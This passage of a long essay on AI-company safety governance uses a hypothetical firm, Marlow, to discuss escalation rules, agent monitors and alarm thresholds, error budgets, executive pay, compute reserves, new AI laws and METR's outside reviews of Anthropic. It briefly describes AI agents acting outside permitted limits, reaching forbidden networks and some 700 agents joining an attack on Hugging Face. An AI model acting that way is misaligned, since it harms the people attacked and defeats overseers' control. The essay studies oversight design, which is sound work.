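OpenAI said that it referred users to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that this account had not appeared to meet that threshold. SeekYourSounds also reports that the company was cautious because a police visit can distress the account holder.

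Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government said that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting arranged earlier, and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. OpenAI asked for a police contact the following day. The employees at the meeting may not have known what the misuse investigators knew.

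The ban had not kept Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT either. OpenAI discovered a second account only after police named the attacker, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

On 26 February OpenAI said it had changed its rules. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, said the company would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered it today, according to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*. Altman later apologised for the failure to alert the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

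In this case, the staff who saw the danger were heard, so a faster message would not have changed the decision, which depended on the threshold and on who applied it. OpenAI's assurance about this one account is weak evidence that the new threshold is right, because referring every violent conversation would also have caught it. To judge the rule, we would need to know how many harmless people are reported under it.

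### Marlow's escalation rules

Marlow writes down what staff must report, to whom and by when, and what happens if nobody answers.

| What someone sees | Who must hear | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained behaviour, no sign of harm | Owner of the closest risk | End of the working day | After two working days, the owner's manager takes over |
| A missing safeguard, or dangerous replies to users | Risk owner, engineer on call | One hour | After two hours, the engineer restricts the feature |
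| An agent acting outside its permitted limits | Risk owner, incident lead, the team running the work | 15 minutes | After 30 minutes, the work stops automatically |
| A user who may be about to hurt someone | Head of the misuse team, lawyer on duty | One hour | After one more hour, the senior investigator decides alone |

The left-hand column describes what people see, so they can report it without first working out what it means. An agent that reaches a forbidden network belongs in the third row even if the engineer who notices thinks it is harmless. Anyone unsure between two rows uses the more urgent one.

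The defaults limit the harm when a message goes unanswered. With Marlow's medical fault, a two-hour wait lets through about eight dangerous replies, far fewer than would get through if the warning sat unread all weekend. Restricting the feature will sometimes annoy users needlessly, but the risk owner can lift the restriction as soon as they have checked the evidence.

Staff send warnings directly to the people in the table instead of going through their managers. If each person in a chain passes on the important part of a message 80% of the time, it gets through three handovers only about half the time. Managers receive a copy, though they may dislike hearing about a problem in their own team at the same time as everyone else.

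Every report goes into one shared log, under the name of the system it concerns. Logging a report takes about ten minutes. A responder who opens a new incident searches the log for that system before doing anything irreversible. With such a log, OpenAI's leaders could have found the message board on 5 July by looking up the service that had failed. Reports from customers and outside researchers go into the same log with the same deadlines. Marlow hides users' names and the details of unrepaired security holes from most readers, but those readers can still see that a report exists.

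Anyone on call may pause work, but restarting it requires a second person who doesn't need the results. That person writes down what caused the problem, what else the log contains about the system, and what would make them stop the work again. This step might add a day to the pause. If the cause is still unknown, the work can restart only in a smaller form, with someone watching it.

Anyone who sends a warning gets a written answer within five working days, with the reason if nothing will change. Before Marlow dismisses someone who has filed a warning in the past year, a board member reviews the case. Someone who expects to lose their job could file a warning for protection, so only warnings filed before the disciplinary case began trigger a review.

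A few signs indicate that the rules aren't working. A team that has filed no reports for six months may have stopped bothering. Two entries made months apart may describe the same fault in different words. The person who asked for a restart may also have signed off on it, or an alert may stay "under observation" long after the work it concerns has finished.

### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose Marlow's agents carry out 200,000 tasks a year and four go dangerously wrong. Marlow can set its monitor to raise an alarm at slight signs of danger or only at strong ones. A false alarm costs $250 on average, because most take an engineer 20 minutes to dismiss but some lead to a pause.

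| Setting | Dangerous tasks caught | False alarms a year | Cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight suspicion | 3.8 of 4 | 400 | $100,000 |
| Strong suspicion | 2 of 4 | 10 | $2,500 |

The sensitive setting catches 1.8 more dangerous tasks for an extra $97,500, or about $54,000 each. That is worth paying if an average incident would cost more than that, and a break-in at another company surely would.

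The calculation assumes that engineers take the four-hundredth alarm as seriously as the tenth. With the sensitive setting, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real, and an engineer who has dismissed 50 in a row will expect to dismiss the next. Marlow can have a second, more thorough monitor check each alarm before it wakes anyone. It can also mix in a few test alarms with known answers and count how many the engineers wrongly dismiss.

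Some alarms will go unanswered, so the work has to stop automatically when nobody responds. If the person on call and the deputy each independently miss one page in 20, they will both miss one in 400, or about one a year. The true figure is probably higher, because a network failure could cut off both phones at once.

A pause must also cover enough agents to contain the problem. Stopping one agent disrupts almost no work, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and the rest would have carried on. Marlow stops every agent on the same test and leaves unrelated work running.

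Warnings about people need a different balance, because a company can restart a test but can't undo a police visit. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two belong to people who will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 20 accounts to the police, including one of the two. Under a looser rule, it refers 200, including both.

Under the looser rule, the company gives the police 180 more names, one of which belongs to an attacker. If the police can prevent a third of the attacks they hear about, preventing one takes 540 extra referrals, 537 of them about people who would not have attacked anyone. Some of these people would be frightened, and a few might be harmed during the police visit. Many people would still accept this to prevent a school shooting, but the company should make the choice knowingly, with legal advice, before it has to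 decide about a particular user.

The company can also improve the odds by reviewing the accounts more closely. If an investigator and a specialist in violent threats each spend an hour on every one of the 200 accounts, the reviews take 400 hours a year and should remove many jokes and works of fiction. If the company doesn't refer an account, it can check for new accounts by the same person and reopen the case if one appears.

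### Rehearsing the rules

Marlow's weekend drill for the medical-risk owner measures how quickly one person responds. Marlow also runs a longer drill every quarter to test whether information passes intact between teams. Each quarterly drill takes six people two hours, for a total of 48 working hours a year.

In a drill, the organiser gives an evaluator three facts about an invented fault and asks them to report it. An hour later, the incident lead writes down what they know about the fault. If the lead has heard that "an agent misbehaved" but not that it contacted other agents, the report form needs a question about whether the agent contacted others.

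In some drills the risk owner doesn't answer, so that Marlow can see whether the deputy gets the page and whether the automatic stop works. Marlow tries the stop on a real but unimportant job, because a stop that has never been tested may not work. Drills at night and during holidays give more realistic results than a drill everybody knows about in advance.

The team also rehearses a restart. One person plays a researcher who is three days late and wants to resume. The organiser has hidden a related six-week-old report in the log, and the approver passes only if they find it.

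New on-call staff work through the case of 27 June using the facts OpenAI's responders had, and have 30 minutes to decide. They know how the real case ended, so the organiser mixes that case with invented ones in which the alert was harmless. Marlow counts a drill as failed if the on-call engineer asks permission before stopping the work, because the rules already permit the engineer to stop it.

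## Changing pay, budgets and targets so that safety work counts

Marlow's on-call engineer may now stop dangerous work without asking, but the incentives the auditor found haven't changed. The head of product still earns more when updates launch, the infrastructure team still has to cut its costs by 5%, and evaluators still earn promotions by publishing papers. A company can change these incentives through error budgets, pay, reserved resources, targets and promotions, although staff can game all of them.

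### Error budgets

Google's reliability engineers use error budgets to settle the conflict between developers and operations staff over new releases. Both sides agree on a reliability target, and the *error budget* is the amount of failure the target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that receives a million requests in four weeks and aims to answer 99.9% of them correctly, so it may fail 1,000 times. Releases go ahead while failures stay within that number. Once failures exceed it, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again.

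A developer who rushes out a poor update risks delaying the next one, and operations staff have little reason to resist a release while the error budget lasts. Stopping changes when the budget runs out also removes a common cause of failure. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. Any incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. The chief technology officer settles disputes about how much of the budget has been used.

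Google Cloud (2018) treats a freeze as a last resort and suggests that teams first agree to shift time from features to reliability. Another Google Cloud post describes a gradual response based on one Google reliability team's policy. Automatic alerts warn the reliability engineers, who ask the developers for help if they need it. The reliability engineers block releases once the 30-day budget has run out and nobody has found the cause.

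Marlow applies the idea to its filters. It requires 99.99% of its 10 million daily requests to pass through a filter, so 1,000 a day, or 30,000 a month, may miss it. If a routing fault made 0.8% of requests (the share affected by Anthropic's 2025 fault) skip the filter, 80,000 a day would go unchecked. The month's allowance would run out in nine hours, and launches would freeze.

Marlow's existing alarm, with its 99.9% threshold, would catch such a fault within minutes. The budget is more useful for smaller faults. If 0.05% of requests skip the filter, the alarm doesn't go off, but the 5,000 misses a day use up the allowance in six days.

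The freeze applies to product launches and to the infrastructure team's cost-saving changes, so a missing filter now delays both teams' work. A product manager with a launch on Thursday has a reason to ask on Monday whether the filters are working, and to support an engineer who wants two days to repair them.

Marlow lifts a launch freeze once engineers have repaired the cause and the filters have met their target for seven days in a row. That costs about $230,000 in sales, which is enough to matter to the head of product. If Marlow waited for the bad day to drop out of the 30-day count, one nine-hour fault could stop launches for almost a month and cost about $1 million in sales.

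Teams can game the budget by changing what counts as a pass. When Marlow's medical filter is down, a crude list of medical words replaces it. If requests checked only against the list counted as misses, 43 minutes of outages would use up ten months' allowance. If they always counted as passes, the infrastructure team could leave the real filter off for weeks and still meet the target. Marlow counts them as passes for up to an hour a month. A filter that approved everything would also meet the target, but Marlow's hourly test requests would expose it.

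A company can also set the target too low from the start. The targets in Google's *Example SLO Document* come from four weeks of measurements, some rounded in the service's favour, and had not yet been checked against users' experience. If Marlow's filters had covered 99.5% of requests last month and Marlow adopted that figure as its target, 50,000 unchecked requests a day would become acceptable.

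Teams can also exploit exemptions. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has overspent its budget may keep working on features if a company-wide network problem caused the outage. The exemption is fair, but it gives the team a reason to blame the network. At Marlow, the internal auditor, who has nothing to launch, decides which exemptions apply.

Error budgets suit failures that are frequent, small and roughly equal in harm. If 1,000 random requests a day missed the filter and one reply in 100,000 contained dangerous medical advice, Marlow would expect one unchecked dangerous reply every 100 days. But an attacker who finds an unfiltered route can send hundreds of requests through it every day without exhausting the budget.

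The count of missed requests also gives almost no warning of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one missed request in 100 million leads to a disaster. At 30,000 misses a month, Marlow would expect one disaster in about 280 years. If the risk became ten times worse, the count would look the same, and Marlow would probably still see no disaster for decades. A company also can't sensibly set a quota of disasters and wait until it is used up. For such risks, it needs a launch gate and safeguards that it tests beforehand.

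### Paying executives for security

Microsoft is a clear example of a large technology company changing executives' pay after safety failures. In 2023 Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems. In April 2024 a US government review board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. The next month Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that security would determine a third of the individual part of their cash bonuses.

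Microsoft's 2025 proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, contains the first results. Security determined 10% of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus. The possible criteria were finding and reducing cybersecurity risks, responding to attacks faster through automation, customers' trust and a "security mindset culture". The board's independent directors gave him 140% out of a possible 200%. They cited his leadership, progress in all six parts of the company's security programme, and the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on it.

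Nadella's target cash bonus was $7.5 million, so the security score was worth $750,000 at target and $1.05 million at 140%. His target pay for the year, including salary and stock, was $60 million, so a little over 1% of it depended on the security score.

His stock awards, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth in four parts of the business and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Revenue from Azure, the company's cloud computing business, grew 34.58% by the measure used for pay, short of the 36.76% target. On the payout scale in the proxy statement, one more percentage point of growth would have been worth about $1.2 million to him at target value, more than he received for the whole security score.

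A small share of pay can still matter, because a low score would embarrass an executive and show other managers what the board cares about. But directors score security by judgement, and much of the evidence they cited describes effort, so an executive can raise the score by assigning more engineers and starting more programmes, even if intrusions are just as frequent.

The year before the new category took effect, Nadella asked for a smaller bonus because of the security failures. The board cut it by more than $5 million, to $5.2 million. A score of zero for security in 2025 would have cost him only $1.05 million compared with the score he got. Boards using their discretion can evidently cut pay by more than this formula would, though they may be less willing to do so when the chief executive hasn't asked.

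Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, attributes the fall to weaker Xbox revenue. His cash bonus rose from $9.6 million to $10.3 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. The largest changes in his pay still came from the stock awards.

None of this shows whether the new bonus made Microsoft more secure, because the company started a huge security programme at about the same time. It was under pressure from the government and its customers, and would probably have started the programme without changing the bonus.

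### Holding pay back

An annual bonus can easily reward a year's work before anyone knows how safe the work was. Microsoft's 2025 bonus year ended on 30 June, and in July hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software. Meta's costs came much later. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had raised the subject for years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

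Banks faced the same problem after 2008, when loans that had earned people bonuses went bad. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, recommended that banks hold back 40% to 60% of senior staff's bonuses for at least three years. Britain later required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. Withholding a bonus is easier than recovering it, since a former employee may have spent the money or fight the claim in court.

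Boards sometimes use these powers. After staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, its board cancelled or reclaimed more than $130 million of two executives' pay. But the board acted in 2016 and 2017, years after the practice began, so the threat of losing pay had not prevented it.

Microsoft can also reclaim bonuses and stock from senior executives if it has to correct its accounts, or if an executive committed, knew about or deliberately ignored a serious legal or compliance violation. An AI model could harm many users without either condition being met, so an AI company would have to add safety failures as a separate condition to cover such cases.

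The amount an employee can lose matters as much as how long the bonus is delayed. Suppose Marlow pays its head of product $10,000 for each update that launches on time and nothing for one that doesn't. If Marlow holds the bonus for a year and cancels it when the update proves faulty, the head of product can still expect to earn more by launching on time than by waiting, unless a fault is certain. With a 25% chance of a fault, the expected bonus is $7,500 for launching on time and nothing for waiting.

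If Marlow counts the harm to users, it should delay an update when the chance of a fault exceeds 10%. For the head of product to have the same incentive, a faulty launch would have to cost them $100,000, or ten launch bonuses. Marlow launches 12 updates a year, so it would have to hold back almost a whole year's bonuses and be ready to cancel most of them over one fault.

Few managers would accept that without a higher salary, and anyone with $100,000 at stake has a strong reason to hide a fault until the money arrives. It is cheaper to stop tying bonuses to the launch date. Marlow ends the launch bonus and holds back a quarter of the head of product's remaining bonus for two years. The board can cancel the withheld part if the head of product ignored or hid a written warning, but not for an honest mistake. The head of product can then lose money by hiding a fault, but not by admitting one.

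### What AI companies have disclosed

Leading AI developers have disclosed little evidence that they tie executives' pay to the safety of their models. Microsoft's category for executive pay covers cybersecurity, which overlaps with AI safety but doesn't include problems such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes its executives' pay, most of which is stock they receive by staying at the company. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that this stock is meant to retain executives and align them with long-term shareholder value. Some awards granted in 2026 also depend on the IPO. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025* reports both conditions, and also that SpaceX, which owns xAI, has promised Elon Musk shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it puts a million people on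 Mars. None of these reported conditions concerns the safety of AI models.

A company might still reward safety through individual reviews that outsiders never see. Anthropic also relies on ownership to protect its mission. Its seven founders are to control 50.1% of the votes on major matters, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. If a delayed launch cut the value of a founder's shares by $1 billion, the founder would lose $200 million and the charities $800 million. The pledge should weaken the founders' incentive to raise the share price, although a founder who cares about those charities may still want to raise as much for them as possible.

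Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public's interests against shareholders' profits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this status doesn't by itself align directors' incentives with the public interest. Control by founders also doesn't directly help an engineer whose manager wants an update released by Friday.

Pay further down a company can work against safety. In November 2026 Microsoft announced larger stock awards for the best performers in its Azure division and tougher reviews for those who fall short, according to Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'*. The head of the division cited intense competition in AI. Whether this helps safety depends on what managers count as "exceptional impact". Larger awards should encourage work such as closing a security hole before anyone exploits it if managers count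 that work, but they strengthen the existing incentive to put growth ahead of safety if managers mostly count growth.

### Reserving resources for safety

A company can reserve staff or computing power for safety work so that other teams can't take them, instead of changing what people earn. OpenAI tried this in July 2023, when it promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over the next four years.

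Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team that much. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its usage was far below 20%. Jan Leike wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The team lasted less than one of the promised four years.

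The wording of the promise made it hard to enforce. According to Fortune, staff never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little at first and most at the end. OpenAI could therefore have given the team almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on schedule.

The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company's capacity triples every year, a fixed amount that starts as 20% of the total will be only 6.7% of it after one year and 2.2% after two. Such a promise needs to specify what the percentage applies to, how much the team gets each month, who can refuse a request and who reports what the team received.

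OpenAI's more recent figure is that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. This figure covers one safeguard and doesn't guarantee any team a share of computing power. But it has an advantage over the 2023 promise because the monitoring grows with the work, so nobody has to win approval for more chips each time.

Marlow moves the health filter's cost of $2,000 a day into a separate safeguards budget of $3,000 a day, which the deputy head of safety controls. It leaves the filter out of the infrastructure team's cost per request, where it would cancel out the team's savings.

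The infrastructure team could now charge ordinary running costs to the safeguards budget, so each item in it needs the deputy head's approval. Safety staff are tempted to run pointless tests at the end of the quarter so that they don't lose unspent money. Marlow therefore lets them lend spare capacity to other teams and take it back with a day's notice, without reducing the next quarter's budget. Every month the finance department reports how much the safety staff asked for, received and used, which would reveal a persistent shortfall long before anyone resigned over it.

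### Shared targets and promotions

Ordinary targets can also make safety work visible. Under Thurgood's policy, if one type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's error budget, the team must make the problem a top priority in its plan for the next quarter. Other teams at Google can read these plans, and managers hold teams to them. In 2024, Microsoft made security part of every employee's performance review. This reaches far more people than an executive bonus, but employees whose jobs barely involve security may simply write the expected paragraph in their review.

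Marlow's product, research and infrastructure teams share one goal for the year, which is to release 12 updates on the agreed dates with no serious faults that someone outside the company discovers first. Faults that staff find first don't count, because counting them would give the teams a reason to stop looking. If a written warning delays a launch, the due date moves by the same number of days, so the product manager doesn't miss a target because a tester spoke up.

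Teams can miss a shared goal even when they work well. If each update has a 2% chance that outsiders will find a serious problem despite everyone's care, the chance of this happening at least once in a year of 12 updates is 22%. Individuals may also leave the effort to others, since everyone gets the same result. Marlow therefore uses the goal in team reviews but attaches no large bonus to it. The evaluators don't share the goal, because a target of 12 launches would give them a reason to approve doubtful updates.

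Evaluators need another route to promotion. Astro Teller, who runs X, a laboratory for ambitious projects at Google's parent company, said in a 2016 talk that the lab promotes people and pays bonuses to teams for ending their own failing projects. A project that will never work is easier to give up than a popular update with a possible fault, but in both cases people are more likely to bring bad news if it doesn't damage their careers.

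Marlow's promotion panel reads two of each candidate's warnings and two of their approvals, and judges whether the evidence available at the time supported them. A well-argued false alarm counts in the candidate's favour. Rewarding only correct warnings would give people credit too rarely. Marlow's testers give about one correct warning a year, so with five evaluators, each would wait an average of five years for credit. Rewarding every stopped launch would encourage needless objections. The review takes about half a day per candidate, and panel members still have to resist judging each decision by how it turned out.

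Rotation lets staff experience the other team's problems. Google has a programme in which product developers spend six months with its reliability engineers. A Marlow developer who has spent time reading dangerous medical replies will probably take the next warning about them more seriously. But if a new arrival needs a month to learn the job, a sixth of a six-month rotation goes on training. Developers may also hesitate to block a launch by the team they expect to rejoin, so Marlow doesn't let visiting staff decide on updates from their own team.

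After a year, the auditor can check whether the infrastructure team has become quicker with safety requests that bring it no other benefit. Before the changes, it finished three of 12 such requests within a month. If it now finishes eight of 12, that is encouraging, although a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The auditor also has to check that the requests haven't become easier and that the filters the team installed work.

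| Instrument | Incentive problem it addresses | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Error budget | Teams lose nothing when a safeguard fails in small ways | Redefine a pass, or blame an outside cause |
| Security or safety score in pay | Executives earn far more from growth than from safety | Show effort instead of results |
| Deferred or recoverable pay | The bonus arrives before the harm does | Hide faults until the money is safe |
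| Reserved money or computing power | A safeguard spoils the results of the team that installs it | Use a vague percentage, or charge ordinary costs to the reserve |
| Shared launch goal | One team gets the credit for a launch and others deal with its faults | Leave the work to colleagues, or hide faults |
| Promotion credit for warnings | Stopping a release can damage a career | Raise needless objections |
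| Rotation between teams | Staff don't see the harm their work causes elsewhere | Go easy on the team they will return to |

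## Checking the arrangement from outside the company

Marlow can change its own teams' incentives but not its competitors'. If a rival wins customers by skipping six days of testing, Marlow's chief executive will feel pressure to skip them too. Many people conclude that internal rules eventually give way to competition, and that governments therefore have to change the incentives for every company at once.

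Suppose Marlow and one rival each earn $10 million a year when both test carefully. A company that launches hastily takes $2 million from a careful competitor but loses $1 million in refunds. If only Marlow is hasty, it earns $11 million and the rival earns $8 million. If both are hasty, each earns $9 million. Marlow therefore gains $1 million from haste whatever the rival does, although both companies earn more when neither is hasty than when both are. A fine can remove that gain, but it has to exceed $4 million if the regulator catches only one offender in four.

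CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* quotes Joseph Miller, founder of the campaign group PauseAI UK, who thinks companies "probably aren't going to do it without the government stepping in". Anthropic's safety policy fits this view. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it wants every developer to be required to do, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic can change either part at any time, so thezvi treats the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments. But companies sometimes hold back despite competition, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did when they paused expensive training in 2026.

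Outside rules may produce little except paperwork. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee who wants people to look beyond rules and laws to companies' culture. thezvi agrees and argues that determined people can game any rule.

Rules can also favour large firms. If Marlow sells $40 million a year, a $600,000 outside review takes 1.5% of its sales. A company with sales of $10 billion would pay 0.006%. Laws can lag behind practice too. OpenAI ended or rearranged four safety teams in 26 months, so a law that required a particular team might be out of date before it took effect.

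Size thresholds can spare small companies most of the cost, and a law can require a result without prescribing a team. Empty paperwork is harder to prevent, because it is much easier for an inspector to check that a document exists than to check whether anyone follows it.

### What the laws require

Three sets of rules deal with how developers of the most capable models organise their safety work. They differ most in their penalties.

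| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Underlying duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

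The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to fulfil them. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories have to assign four jobs: oversight by the board or one of its committees, ownership of the risks by managers, support and monitoring by a senior person, and assurance by internal auditors or their equivalent. The senior person may not also run research or product development. Everyone with one of these jobs should get the staff, money, information and computing power it needs.

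The chapter also covers *risk culture*, the habits that influence how staff treat danger. Its signs of a healthy culture include staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys in which employees are comfortable raising concerns. An assessor could use this list at Marlow almost unchanged. The survey is the weakest item because employees who doubt its anonymity will give reassuring answers.

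SB 53 is less specific. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including its internal governance practices. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from using its models internally. But the company writes the framework, so California can mostly enforce only what the company chose to promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, quotes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" beside its main policy and put nothing binding on internal use in it.

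The law makes it harder to drop a promise unnoticed, because developers must publish any important change to their frameworks within 30 days and explain why they made it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards before it reached the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Anthropic's main list of changes did not include this one, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it.

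New York's act follows California's closely but gives companies less time to report an incident. All these deadlines start when a company knows about the incident, so they don't help when a warning never reaches the people who would file the report. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after its investigators made the connection, but about eight weeks after staff first saw signs of trouble.

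If a month's delay would cost a large developer $500 million in sales, a $1 million American fine would hardly affect its decision whether to delay. A fine of 3% of a $20 billion turnover would be $600 million, more than the lost sales. The American fines matter more for the publicity and lawsuits they could bring. Regulators have not had these powers long enough to show how they will use them.

Marlow is too small for the heaviest duties, and its medical fault isn't a catastrophic risk, but it can still copy the code's division of jobs.

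### Proposals for a federal law

Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte and Democratic Rep. Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they follow it. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in three years would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. That organisation would judge whether the framework, if followed, is good enough, including when staff use the model internally. This goes further than SB 53, because a company can fully comply with a framework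 that is too weak.

The bill's supporters and critics disagree mainly about who should do the checking. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. It also wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent. Amuse on X worries that only a handful of verifiers will qualify, leaving companies to wait months for an appointment and causing new companies to run out of money. The bill would have a government auditor examine the market for verifiers every year. Rep. Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself.

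A developer that hires its own verifier has a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill includes rules on conflicts of interest and lets the government revoke a verifier's licence, but that might happen only after a lenient verifier has approved several models. If an agency assigned the verifier, the developer couldn't choose a lenient one, but it might get one that knows little about its systems.

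OpenAI backs mandatory outside audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a vote in December. Trahan's office said the bill would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. A company may therefore have to reorganise its compliance work soon after setting it up.

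Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. The Next Web reported that the draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. thezvi judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so many state rules, thezvi did not consider it clearly better than no law at all. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

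In November 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Sacks had made the same charge against Anthropic a year earlier. Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. Even if they are, their proposal could still burden small competitors most, so the thresholds in the final text matter more than anyone's motives.

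### What reviewers could establish at Anthropic

Outside evaluators already work at some companies by invitation. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things Anthropic thinks an evaluator needs: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much difference access makes.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A careful outside reviewer can find such mistakes if given the right documents.

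Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the company's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low. However, Anthropic had left examples out of the public version that made its monitoring look weaker, so the published report alone gave too favourable an impression.

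METR saw much more for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data, but Anthropic refused a few requests and METR called its flow of information "relatively narrow", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

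Brinsa also writes that the public version of Anthropic's August report put the speed-up of the company's research at less than a factor of two, while the private version gave a less certain estimate and described a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what current ones had done. We can't tell whether the review influenced that decision.

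The public can check little of this. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the kinds of evidence affected. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

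His reason is plausible, since faster rivals would make the risks worse. But readers have to trust both METR's reading of the evidence and the company's choice of what to hide. A regulator or a second evaluator with access to the full text could check both without publishing anything.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026), six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within narrow categories, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish. The November assessment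 began before this arrangement and separately from it, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, so its redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

Access doesn't make an evaluator independent. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and entirely dependent on the company's permission. He quotes METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes a similar point about size, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers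 employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag).

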